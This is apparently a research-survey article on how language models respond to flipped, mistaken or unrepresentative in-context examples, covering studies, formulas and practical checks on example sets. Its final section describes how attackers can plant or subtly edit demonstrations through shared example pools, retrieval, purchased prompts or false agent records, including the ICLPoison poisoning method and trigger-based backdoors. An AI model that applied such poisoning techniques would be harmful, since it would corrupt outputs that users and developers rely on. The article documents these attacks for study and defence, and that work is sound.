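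That conclusion may be too strong for current models. The prompts were short by today's standards, so nobody could check whether hundreds more examples would have closed the gap. The study also left out models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use to turn a language model into an assistant.

### Why larger models move further

Larger models override their priors more readily, which is surprising because they know more and should have stronger priors. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, based on two simplified settings that they could analyse exactly. In both, a small model uses only the most important features of its input. A larger model also uses less important features, including some that are useless for the task, so more of what the examples contain affects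 its output.

In the simpler case, the task is to predict a number from several features of the input. The size of the model is the number of features it can use. Suppose a small model that uses r features already has everything the task requires, while a larger one uses r′ features. If the prompt contains M examples, the larger model's additional error is approximately

extra error ≈ (r′ − r)/M × (S + σ²)

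where S measures the strength of the true pattern and σ² the amount of random error in the labels. With 16 examples, going from 4 features to 12 adds half of S + σ². With 64 examples, it adds an eighth. More label noise increases the larger model's disadvantage, and more examples reduce it. When the extra features are relevant to the task, the larger model also gains something by using them, so it may do better overall.

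In the other case, there are two possible labels, which depend on a pair of features, and a model's size is its number of attention heads. A small model that covers two features takes in half as much irrelevant variation as a large model that covers eight, measured by the average squared size of that variation.

Shi and colleagues then ran flipped-label tests on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples in each prompt. The larger models lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, both with and without training for chat. In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both the review and the added sentence.

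This analysis explains sensitivity to noise better than it explains override. In the number-prediction case, training draws the rules at random and every rule is exactly as likely as its reverse, so the model has no prior against a reversed rule. A real language model has a strong prior against calling praise "negative". The analysis shows why a larger model might learn more from its examples, but not why those examples should outweigh something the model already knows.

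Larger models may not be better at distinguishing a deliberate rule from a mistake. If the same tendency to absorb details makes a model follow both, a developer who chooses a larger model because it follows users' conventions may also get one that bad labels mislead more easily.

### Can small models flip their labels?

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence was a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task. But this measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. For a favourable review, for example, the true label is "POS" and the flipped label is "NEG". Even a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score zero, so the measure cannot show whether models can flip their labels.

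The accuracy figures from the same study are much more informative because, with only two labels, every answer that isn't the ordinary label must be the flipped one. The table shows how often seven of the models gave the flipped label for film reviews, by number of flipped examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
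| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |

Some of these answers are ordinary mistakes, since the same models mislabelled 6% to 16% of reviews even with eight correct examples. Most of the models gave flipped answers well above that rate. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the reversal nearly two-thirds of the time, even though the prompt included an instruction to classify sentiment. Every model in the table was still moving towards the flipped labels when the experiment stopped at eight examples, so we don't know where they would have ended up with more.

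Within this range, a model's size did not reliably predict how often it followed the reversal. Gemma's 4-billion-parameter model did so less often than either the smaller or the larger version. The Llama comparison mostly agrees with the Flan-PaLM result, because the base model gave more flipped answers than the instruction-tuned one on four of the five two-label tasks.

Krishna Kumar also argues that flipped examples make models incoherent, and there is better evidence for this when a task has more than two labels. In the test with news articles, the examples labeled each of four topics as the next one in a cycle, so world news became "sports" and sport became "business". After eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the ordinary topic 43.9% of the time, the demonstrated one 20.8% of the time, and an answer that followed neither rule about 35% of the time. When the examples were correct,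 it named the right topic 85.6% of the time. A user who invents a complicated set of labels could therefore get answers that are wrong under both the ordinary labels and the invented ones.

Language models that aren't pure transformers also respond to flipped labels. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to look back over the whole prompt. State-space models update a compact internal state as they process the prompt, and hybrid models combine the two designs. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared seven models across the three types, each with roughly one billion parameters. They replaced every correct answer with a particular wrong one, both in the examples and in the answer key. All seven models scored higher with examples than without, and the transformers improved most as the number of examples grew.

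The improvement is relative to prompts with no examples, where nothing indicates that the labels are flipped, so models score badly. With examples, each model followed the new rule more often, but a model could improve substantially and still give the ordinary answer most of the time.

All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Related experiments suggest that newer models are more capable. In the translation study by Wu and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5.5 with reasoning almost always adopted new word meanings on request. But those prompts stated the definitions, so the result doesn't show how many unexplained examples GPT-5.5 would need before it changed its answer.

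### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A theory that predicted how many examples a model needs would be more useful than a separate experiment for every model and task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) offers the leading candidate. It proposes that a model treats the prompt as evidence about a hidden "concept", such as the topic of a document or the rule behind a list of labels. As Gupta and colleagues summarise the theory, models develop the ability to learn from examples in the prompt because training documents are coherent over long stretches. Working out what kind of document it is reading helps a model predict the next word of a recipe or a legal contract. The model would identify the pattern in a list of labelled reviews in the same way.

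Bigelow and colleagues express the idea as a weighted average. If x is the prompt, y a possible answer and c a concept that the model learned in training, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x)

with the sum taken over all the concepts. The model predicts what each concept would produce and gives more weight to concepts that fit the prompt. In the earlier calculation with three explanations, eight flipped labels gave a 94.4% probability to a deliberate swap and 5.6% to random labelling. A deliberate swap would produce "negative" for the lamp review 95% of the time and random labelling would do so half the time. The overall probability of "negative" is therefore 0.944 × 0.95 + 0.056 × 0.5, or about 92%.

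Under this theory, the model's predictions resemble the result of this calculation, even if the model doesn't perform it explicitly. If so, consistently flipped labels can displace a familiar rule where random labels cannot, because only the flipped labels fit another rule.

### Predicting the point of override

Bigelow and colleagues turned this account into a formula for how a model's belief changes as examples accumulate. They compare a target concept, such as "the labels are flipped", with everything else:

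log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, all of which fit the target concept. The term b is the log odds before any examples, so it represents the model's prior and is negative when the concept starts out unlikely. The strength of the evidence is γ, and α measures how quickly the value of additional examples declines. The log odds then determine the probability that the model gives the answer the concept calls for:

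probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

When α is zero, every example adds γ to the log odds, as in the ideal calculation. The exponent is 1 − α because real models have been observed to gain less from later examples. If the nth example adds A/n^α, where A is a constant, then N examples add roughly A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) in total, so γ equals A/(1 − α).

The model is equally likely to follow the target concept or not when the log odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero gives γN^(1−α) = −b, and solving for N gives the crossover point:

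N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −4, which corresponds to an initial probability of about 2%, and γ is 1. If α is 0, the crossover comes after 4 examples. If α is 0.5, the exponent 1/(1 − α) is 2, so the crossover comes after 4², or 16, examples.

| Examples | Probability of following them, α = 0 | Probability of following them, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% |
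| 8 | 98% | 24% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

With declining returns, a strong prior takes many more examples to overcome. If b were −8 instead of −4, the crossover would rise from 4 examples to 8 when α is 0, but from 16 to 64 when α is 0.5. In the table, a model with α = 0.5 would almost always keep to its prior after four examples, so a tester who used only short prompts might wrongly conclude that it was incapable of override.

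Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly with prompts that gave a model an unusual personality. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, and supplied up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model towards or away from each persona by altering its internal activations. In the full formula, steering adds a term to the log odds, and this term is zero when the model is only prompted.

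On data held out from the fitting, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities averaged 0.98 (1 is a perfect linear relationship) across five personas. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The formula also worked for two other small models and for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

In a separate test, the model classified sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples that swapped the meanings of the three labels. The correlation was again high, at 0.96, but the model needed substantially more examples than it had for the personas. In terms of the formula, it could have had a stronger prior against the new labels, learned less from each example, or both.

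These results support the Bayesian account as a description of average behaviour. Each curve rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens, as expected if evidence accumulates in log odds. But Bigelow and colleagues estimated four numbers, including the prior, from the same kind of data they wanted to predict. In the main tests, they held out some steering strengths but did not test the formula on an entirely new task. They acknowledge that it fits averages over many prompts better than the raw data. A developer could use it to estimate the crossover for a familiar type of prompt after measuring the model's answers at several prompt lengths. The developer shouldn't expect it to predict the response to one user's eight reviews.

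### Recent examples count for more

The order of the examples affects real models, although it would make no difference in the ideal calculation. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, with all the ordinary labels first, all the flipped labels first, or the two kinds alternating. The models favoured the rule used in the most recent examples.

Researchers can measure this effect precisely with coin tosses, because the correct probabilities are easy to calculate. Gupta and colleagues gave small open models sequences of 100 tosses from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 tosses and 25% for the rest. Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't match the models' predictions well, but a version that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a decay factor after each toss matched them better.

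The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a new toss has a weight of 1, the combined weight of all tosses can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8 new tosses, however long the sequence. The factor for the instruction-tuned version was 0.47, which limits the total to about 2. Instruction tuning also made older tosses count for less in Gemma-2-2B, but it made them count for more in Mistral-7B, raising the factor from 0.69 to 0.91.

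Some preference for recent evidence is sensible. The coin did change halfway through, and a user who switches from one labelling rule to another probably wants the later one. A Bayesian model can allow for such changes. But when the rule stays the same, a model that quickly discounts earlier examples loses good evidence. One or two careless labels at the end of a list could then have much more influence than they should.

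Fading evidence might also help explain the doubt that Kossen and colleagues found. The prior is in the model's weights, so it might not fade even if the evidence from earlier labelled examples were multiplied by 0.47 with each new one. In that case, with b = −4 and each new example adding 1, the log odds would never rise above about −2.1, and the model would follow the examples at most about 11% of the time. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, the log odds keep growing as long as α is below 1, so enough examples can overcome any prior. The two possibilities look alike in short prompts, and only tests with much longer prompts could distinguish them. The decay equation that Gupta and colleagues used doesn't show which is right, because it makes the prior fade along with the evidence.

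Their experiments also show that examples can change a model's predictions even when a statement of the same fact has almost no effect. Every model they tested was biased towards heads before it was shown any tosses. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction tuning generally still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the coin always landed the same way. Showing the models as few as three tosses significantly improved their predictions, though even 100 tosses did not make them exact.

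Label fixation is the tendency to repeat a label that all the examples share. It is further evidence against the Bayesian account, because the ordinary labelling rule often explains such examples.

### Equal answers with unequal resistance

Two models can give the same answer and still differ in how easily new evidence would change it. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in 2 tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both initially thought every possible bias equally likely, each estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, which is 0.5 for both. They then see 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads. The first observer's estimate rises to 0.70, but the second's rises only to 0.57 because it was already based on more tosses.

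Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to test whether language models keep track of how much evidence they have. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a record of 64 tosses written out one by one or a summary of the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two as equivalent. In the six models they ran locally, they picked cases where both versions led to nearly the same estimate, then added 16 new tosses.

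Four of the six models changed their matched estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after a summary as after a record. Qwen3.8-27B changed its estimates 2.5 times as much after a record as after a summary. Qwen3-32B changed its estimates by similar amounts after either one when Li and colleagues asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, but not when they asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses.

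Li and colleagues also calculated how many new tosses each belief was worth, which should always have been 64. Across the nine models and both questions, the written record was worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Because some models give a summary too much weight and others too little, a single correction wouldn't work for all of them.

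Layout also mattered, since the 16 new tosses had no measurable effect on what Llama-3.1-8B predicted next when they continued the line that held the old record instead of starting a new one. In the smaller models, written-out tosses mostly affected which outcome the model predicted next, while a stated probability mostly affected its answer to a question about the coin. That helps explain why the stated bias had so little effect in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, which measured what models predicted next.

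According to Li and colleagues, models make a new estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. Results from models that reasoned before answering support this. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. Records and summaries of 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. The answers followed the written total even when the model had miscounted.

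The study briefly tested three commercial models from 2026. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the equivalent record. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight of nearly 64. Claude always reasons before answering, however, so its result may depend on counts it writes out. These models can evidently come close to Bayesian updating on a simple problem, but the form of the evidence affects at least one of them.

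Unlike a coin, the label "negative" already has a familiar meaning, so the exact figures may not carry over to labels, but the distinction still matters for them. Suppose a long conversation contains 40 reviews with reversed labels, and the software replaces them with a one-line summary to save space. The model may label the lamp review "negative" both before and after the change. But if the user then pastes in a few reviews with ordinary labels, whether the model keeps the reversed rule might depend on whether it has the original reviews or the summary.

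## When some examples are mistaken or unrepresentative

Someone who labels eight reviews by hand can easily get one wrong. If the other seven agree, a model should treat the odd one as a mistake and answer as it would without it, but small models often don't. They can also go wrong when every example is correct, if the set is lopsided or unlike the questions that follow. Even careful users can cause these problems by accident, and an attacker could cause any of them on purpose.

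### One wrong example among several

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, measured how much a single wrong example harms a model's performance on two kinds of puzzle. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. If the examples are 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, three of the four show addition, so 6 ? 3 should be 9. A model that follows the third example, which shows subtraction, will answer 3. In the other kind, made-up words stand for colours and objects, and one example gives the wrong colour.

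Unlike the eight reviews, these puzzles leave a model with no useful prior. Without examples, the four models solved 32% to 42% of the arithmetic puzzles, not far above the rate for guessing among three operations, and no more than 8% of the word puzzles. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Jiao and colleagues gave them four, six or eight examples and corrupted one, trying each position in turn, so the correct examples outnumbered the wrong one by at least three to one.

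The wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. It lowered accuracy even when the other seven examples were right. Qwen3-4B made almost no mistakes with clean examples. When the corrupted example turned one of its right answers in the arithmetic puzzles into a wrong one, the new answer used the corrupted operation 81% of the time, compared with 71% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operations would use the corrupted one half the time, so the corrupted example usually determined which wrong answer the model gave.

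The evidence never justified this. Suppose 5% of examples are wrong, and a wrong one is equally likely to show either of the other two operations. Each correct example then multiplies the odds of the true operation over the corrupted one by 38 (0.95/0.025), and the corrupted example divides them by 38. Three examples against one therefore give odds of 38², or about 1,400 to 1, and seven against one give about three billion to one. Even if 30% of examples were wrong, three against one would still give 22 to 1. When only some labels in a set are flipped, the prior can make careless labelling the best explanation, but here no operation starts with an advantage, so the majority should win.

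All four models reasoned step by step before answering, which evidently did not protect them from the odd example. This reasoning may also have distorted the scores. Jiao and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and, if they found no clearly marked answer to an arithmetic puzzle, took the last number in the text. If a model reached the cap while still working through the odd example, it could have been scored on a number that was not its final answer.

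Jiao and colleagues also found traces of both the correct and the corrupted operation in the models' early and middle layers. The models became confident about what to answer only in the late layers. In one set of measurements with four examples, corrupting one example lowered the probability of the correct operation in the latest layer from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the corrupted operation from zero to 0.22. The corrupted operation then had about a third of the combined probability with one example in four supporting it, which looks more like counting each example as a vote than multiplying the odds from each.

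They trace the failure to two groups of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend disproportionately to examples in certain positions, and their output changes sharply when an example there is wrong. This would help explain why the same corruption did more damage in some positions than in others, even though every example carried equal information. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, show the largest drop in support for the correct operation over the corrupted one.

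Switching off a few of these heads improved accuracy, while switching off random heads reduced it. The largest relative gains were 11.12% from switching off eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 10.33% from switching off five susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B. A relative gain of 11.12% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. In Qwen3-4B, which had often adopted the corrupted operation, no combination gained as much as 2%, so the heads seem to account for little of the problem in that model.

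### Examples that all have the same label

If a user sorts a spreadsheet by label and pastes in the first eight rows, the examples may all be correct but have the same label. This is a serious fault because label fixation cut accuracy to 12% or less in Liu's experiments.

A single example that differs from the rest makes a large difference. Liu asked the models to label short descriptions "dog" or "cat" and scored them only on descriptions of dogs. With a balanced set of eight examples, Qwen3-8B was right 86% of the time. With seven examples labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", it was right 42% of the time, and with all eight labelled "cat" it was never right. Accuracy declined more smoothly in Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. When all the examples were labelled "cat", its accuracy stayed at zero even after Liu doubled their number to 16.

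Liu argues that these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. But, as Liu acknowledges, eight identical labels are also evidence for a task in which the answer never changes. The strength of that evidence depends on whether all the descriptions fitted the shared label, which Liu doesn't make clear. If four of the eight described dogs, the ordinary rule could explain the labels only if four of them were errors. With a 5% error rate, that favours "always answer cat" by a factor of about 130,000, so answering "cat" would be reasonable. If all eight described cats, the ordinary rule would explain the labels perfectly, and a model would have little reason to call the next animal a cat when it barks and fetches sticks.

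The sudden drop at the eighth example is also consistent with Bayesian inference. One "dog" among seven "cats" is strong evidence that the answer can change, so removing it should have a large effect.

Liu puts more weight on the experiment with assorted nonsense labels. Liu expects a Bayesian learner to treat "foo", "vex" and the rest as uninformative, because they correspond to no sensible concept, and to return to "dog". But "answer with one of these invented words" is an intelligible task, and eight examples labelled only with invented words are good evidence for it.

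Liu's other argument concerns the order of events inside the model. Researchers can convert a model's internal state at a given layer into words to estimate what it would answer if it stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, this method gave the right answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, even when every label in the prompt was "cat". By layer 14, it no longer gave the right answer. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overwrites it, which no Bayesian calculation would do.

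There are two reasons for caution. First, Bayesian accounts describe a model's final answers, not the order in which it should compute them. Even a model that correctly applied a reversed rule would have to recognise a favourable review before calling it "negative", so the ordinary answer might well appear halfway through. Second, Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so middle layers that simply lean towards the word "dog" would score nearly 100% without having identified anything. Accuracy also fell with balanced examples, from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% in later ones, so the loss isn't limited to examples with identical labels.

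A separate intervention gives firmer evidence about where the labels take effect. Liu ran Pythia-1B on a prompt with eight "cat" labels but replaced the output of the attention heads in three of its 16 layers with their output from a balanced prompt. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 that the balanced prompt produced. The labels' influence evidently passes through those layers, whether or not the right answer was there beforehand.

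The earlier paper *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) identified late-layer attention heads that copy misleading labels from false examples. Liu points out that copying one misleading label can't explain the result with assorted nonsense words, because there was no single label to copy.

Even when the examples are varied, a model can do poorly on a category whose label is missing from them. In a version with four animals, three models were right 78% to 92% of the time with balanced examples. When the examples covered only cats, birds and fish, the same models recognised dogs 1%, 44% and 46% of the time. Random labels that included "dog" did less harm in two of the three models. Leaving a rare category out of the examples may therefore make it hard for a model to use that category.

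### Correct examples that teach the wrong lesson

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distinguish between an example that is correct and one that is useful. An example is correct if its label is right for the task. Its usefulness depends on the queries the model will face and on the other examples in the prompt:

usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it

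An example with a negative value does harm even if its label is correct. To find such examples, Qiu and colleagues edited sentences from film reviews and updated the labels to match. For instance, changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" turns a positive sentence negative. They gave each model 32 examples, replaced some or all of them with edited ones, and tested it on ordinary sentences. Every example came with an instruction to classify sentiment, so the task was always clear. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

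| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Llama-2-7B would have done far better with no examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the reversal as part of the rule and apply it to sentences that contain no negation. For a model that gives too little weight to "can't", the edited set closely resembles a set of flipped labels, in which warm words are paired with "negative". The examples then look like evidence for an unusual rule, even though the user has made no mistake and wants no such rule.

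Disruption alone explains only part of the loss. When Qiu and colleagues replaced all 32 sentences with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east, Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1%.

The edited examples often helped when the queries also contained negation. On those queries, Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.1% without examples, 37.3% with the ordinary examples most people would choose, and 99.2% with edited ones. Matching the examples to the queries doesn't always help, however. Two of the smallest recent models, Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, did even worse on negated queries with edited examples than with ordinary ones. Llama-2-7B improved from 48.0% with ordinary examples to 88.7% with edited ones, but it scored 93.6% without any examples.

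On harder tasks, clutter in the examples was enough to lower some models' accuracy. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to worked examples of complex maths problems without changing the solutions, and Llama-2-7B's accuracy on clean problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%. The 13-billion-parameter version was unaffected. When the examples for difficult logic puzzles contained irrelevant facts and shuffled premises, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its score with no examples. The largest recent models lost less than two percentage points.

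The best order for a mixed set varied by model. When 28 of the 32 film examples were edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% with the edited ones last and 72.9% with them scattered at random. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with the edited ones last (92.8%) than with them first (85.2%). A rule such as "put your best examples at the end" would therefore have helped one model and hurt the other.

### Losing accuracy to ordinary, correct examples

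The examples that hurt Llama-2-7B were unusual, but Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, found that some vision-language models lose accuracy even after seeing ordinary examples. The main test used photographs from four categories, including cats and aeroplanes. Without examples, Qwen2-VL-2B named the category correctly 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 43% after one correctly labelled photograph and was 38% after 64. It always gave one of the permitted labels, so formatting errors don't explain the drop. Accuracy fell to some degree in eight of the 11 open models studied.

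After one example, Qwen2-VL-2B copied that example's label in 83% of its answers. With four equally common categories, that label would be correct for about a quarter of the new photographs. If the model had also answered correctly every time it didn't copy, it would have scored 25% plus 17%, or 42%. It scored 43%, so copying explains almost the whole drop in accuracy.

Rostami attributes the collapse to examples that conflict with what the model learned in training. That is puzzling, because the labels in these examples were correct and agreed with its training. A tendency to repeat the latest label fits the figures better.

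The effect also appeared in one of four commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, fell from 0.88 without examples to 0.12 with four, then partly recovered with eight. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro held steady. This result comes from a single run with 24 to 40 photographs, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Format may also have contributed, since the commercial models tended to answer at length. Rostami asked for a single word in a related test, but apparently not in this one.

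### Resisting examples and learning from them

A related test replaced the category names with arbitrary words such as "alpha". Rostami uses the two tests to measure separate abilities. Robustness is the change in accuracy as correctly labelled examples are added under the usual names, and learning is the change as examples are added under arbitrary names. The table shows results for the photographs, where guessing would score 25%. The two Qwen2-VL models received at most 16 examples, and the others at most eight.

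| Model | Usual names, from no examples to the most | Arbitrary names, from no examples to the most |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% to 44% | 28% to 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% to 73% | 28% to 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% to 79% | 32% to 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% to 96% | 24% to 61% |

SmolVLM-2B looks fairly robust, but a model that ignored its examples altogether would look even more robust, and it couldn't learn a new rule from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the reverse combination. It lost most of its accuracy under the usual names, yet all four commercial models learned the arbitrary ones, reaching between 50% and 89% with eight examples. Rostami's categories are generous, since Qwen2-VL-7B counts as resistant to the collapse despite losing 17 points, but robustness and the ability to learn new labels clearly don't increase together. Someone choosing a model to apply users' own labels therefore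 needs to test for both.

Rostami improved both abilities in Qwen2-VL-2B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. The smallest adapter sat on the connector, the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. On a task with simple drawn shapes and 16 examples, it raised accuracy under arbitrary names from 0.39 to 0.91 and restored accuracy under the usual names to about 0.99. A larger adapter on the first third of the language model's layers worked about as well, but one of about the same size on the last third reduced accuracy under arbitrary names to 0.08. Rostami infers that the fault lies where the model combines images with their labels, not in the layers that produce the answer.

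Another adapter, covering the connector and the first two-thirds of the layers, was trained only on shapes but also helped with new kinds of picture. Under arbitrary names, Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 0.34 to 0.71 on the photographs and from 0.18 to 0.60 on images of clothing. On the photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 0.38 to 0.68, but InternVL3-2B improved only from 0.22 to 0.36. These tests measured learning, not robustness, so they don't show whether the adapter also stops the collapse on new kinds of picture, and nobody has tried it on a commercial model.

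The paper also describes the training inconsistently. In its equations, the adapter is rewarded for giving the arbitrary name shown in the examples, but in its description of the experiment, the adapter is rewarded for giving the true name. Only the first reward would obviously teach a model to use its examples, so it is worth checking the published code before trying to reproduce the repair.

### Checking a set of examples

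Most of these faults are easy to find before a prompt is used. The simplest check is to count the labels. Every permitted label should appear, including the rare ones, and no label should dominate by accident. If one category really is much more common than the others, the user can say so in the instructions.

To check whether the examples agree, a developer can remove each one in turn and ask the model to label it from the rest. With eight examples, this takes eight prompts. A single wrong example should stand out, because the model labels it from seven correct ones. The model may also mislabel some correct examples, since the wrong one is still in the prompt, so a person should look at every disagreement. If an odd example is a genuine exception, it is worth explaining in words. Otherwise a model may ignore it or, like Qwen3-4B, follow it too readily.

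Developers should test how the order of examples affects the model they plan to use, which they can do without knowing the right answers. They can shuffle the examples several times and run the same queries each time. If many answers change, the content of the examples isn't enough to determine them. Developers can also record how often the answer matches the label of the last example. If the queries are balanced across labels, this should happen about half the time with two labels and a quarter of the time with four.

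Liu recommends ending the prompt with a correct example that has a different label, but mixing the labels throughout the prompt is safer. The recommendation is based on a test in which one "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. Every query in that test was a dog, so a model that merely copied the last label would also have scored 100%, and it would mislabel every cat.

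Rostami proposes adding examples only until the rate of copying starts to climb. This can limit the damage, but it doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. When the photographs had arbitrary names, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.21 under this policy, no better than guessing.

How well the examples match the queries matters most when the queries are more varied than the examples. The developer should collect a few dozen real queries, label them by hand, and compare the model's accuracy with and without the examples. The queries should include hard cases such as negation, sarcasm and mixed reviews, roughly as often as they occur in practice. If accuracy is lower with the examples, removing them one at a time will show which ones lower it. When the model already knows the task, as most do with ordinary sentiment, it may do best with no examples.

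A consistent mistake can pass nearly all of these checks. The eight reversed reviews have four labels of each kind, agree with one another and give the same evidence in any order. Only the comparison with hand-labelled queries could reveal a spreadsheet error, and only if the labeller works from what the user wants rather than from the same spreadsheet.

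## When examples are planted by an attacker

Suppose a rival company wants the model to label favourable reviews of the desk lamp "negative". It can't change the model's weights, but changing the demonstrations in the prompt would be enough. It may not even need to mislabel any of them.

### Where an attacker can reach the examples

Many systems keep a shared pool of labelled examples and draw a few for each prompt. Anyone who can add to or edit the pool can influence prompts they never see. Other systems search for documents that resemble the user's question, so an attacker can publish a page that the search is likely to find. Some companies buy or copy prompts that another party has assembled, and their users cannot see those prompts. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) may save records of finished jobs and retrieve them later as examples, so an attacker can try to add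 a false record.

Attackers also differ in what they want. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on training data, separates untargeted attacks from backdoors, and the distinction applies equally to prompts. An untargeted attack makes a model less accurate in general. A backdoor changes the answer only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the rival company lowered accuracy on all reviews, a routine test would probably reveal it. The same test would miss a backdoor, because the model would still label ordinary reviews correctly.

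### Small edits that lower accuracy

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu et al., 2024) studies untargeted attacks with a method called ICLPoison. The attacker can edit some of the examples in a pool but doesn't know which model will use them, how many will go into each prompt or what the queries will be. The attacker keeps every label and either changes up to five words or characters in a text or adds up to five tokens. To choose the edits, the attacker uses an open model in place of the unknown one and looks for changes that disturb its internal state as much as possible.

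He and colleagues tested eight models on five classification tasks, normally with five examples in each prompt. When they replaced words with near-synonyms throughout the pool of examples, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. Random labels lowered it only to 82.1%. A score of 18.5% is far below guessing, so the model must often have given either an invalid label, which software can easily catch, or the opposite label, which it can't.

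An attacker who controls less of the pool does less damage. Altering 10% of the examples lowered the same model's score by over 7 percentage points, and altering 20% lowered it by 15. If each prompt used five examples drawn at random, about 41% of prompts would contain at least one altered example in the first case and 67% in the second.

He and colleagues report an average loss of about 10% for GPT-4 across three kinds of edit and five tasks. This average is sometimes mistaken for a maximum. The most damaging edit for each task lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6.8 to 16.2 points. These figures come from a pool in which every example was altered, using edits designed on Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

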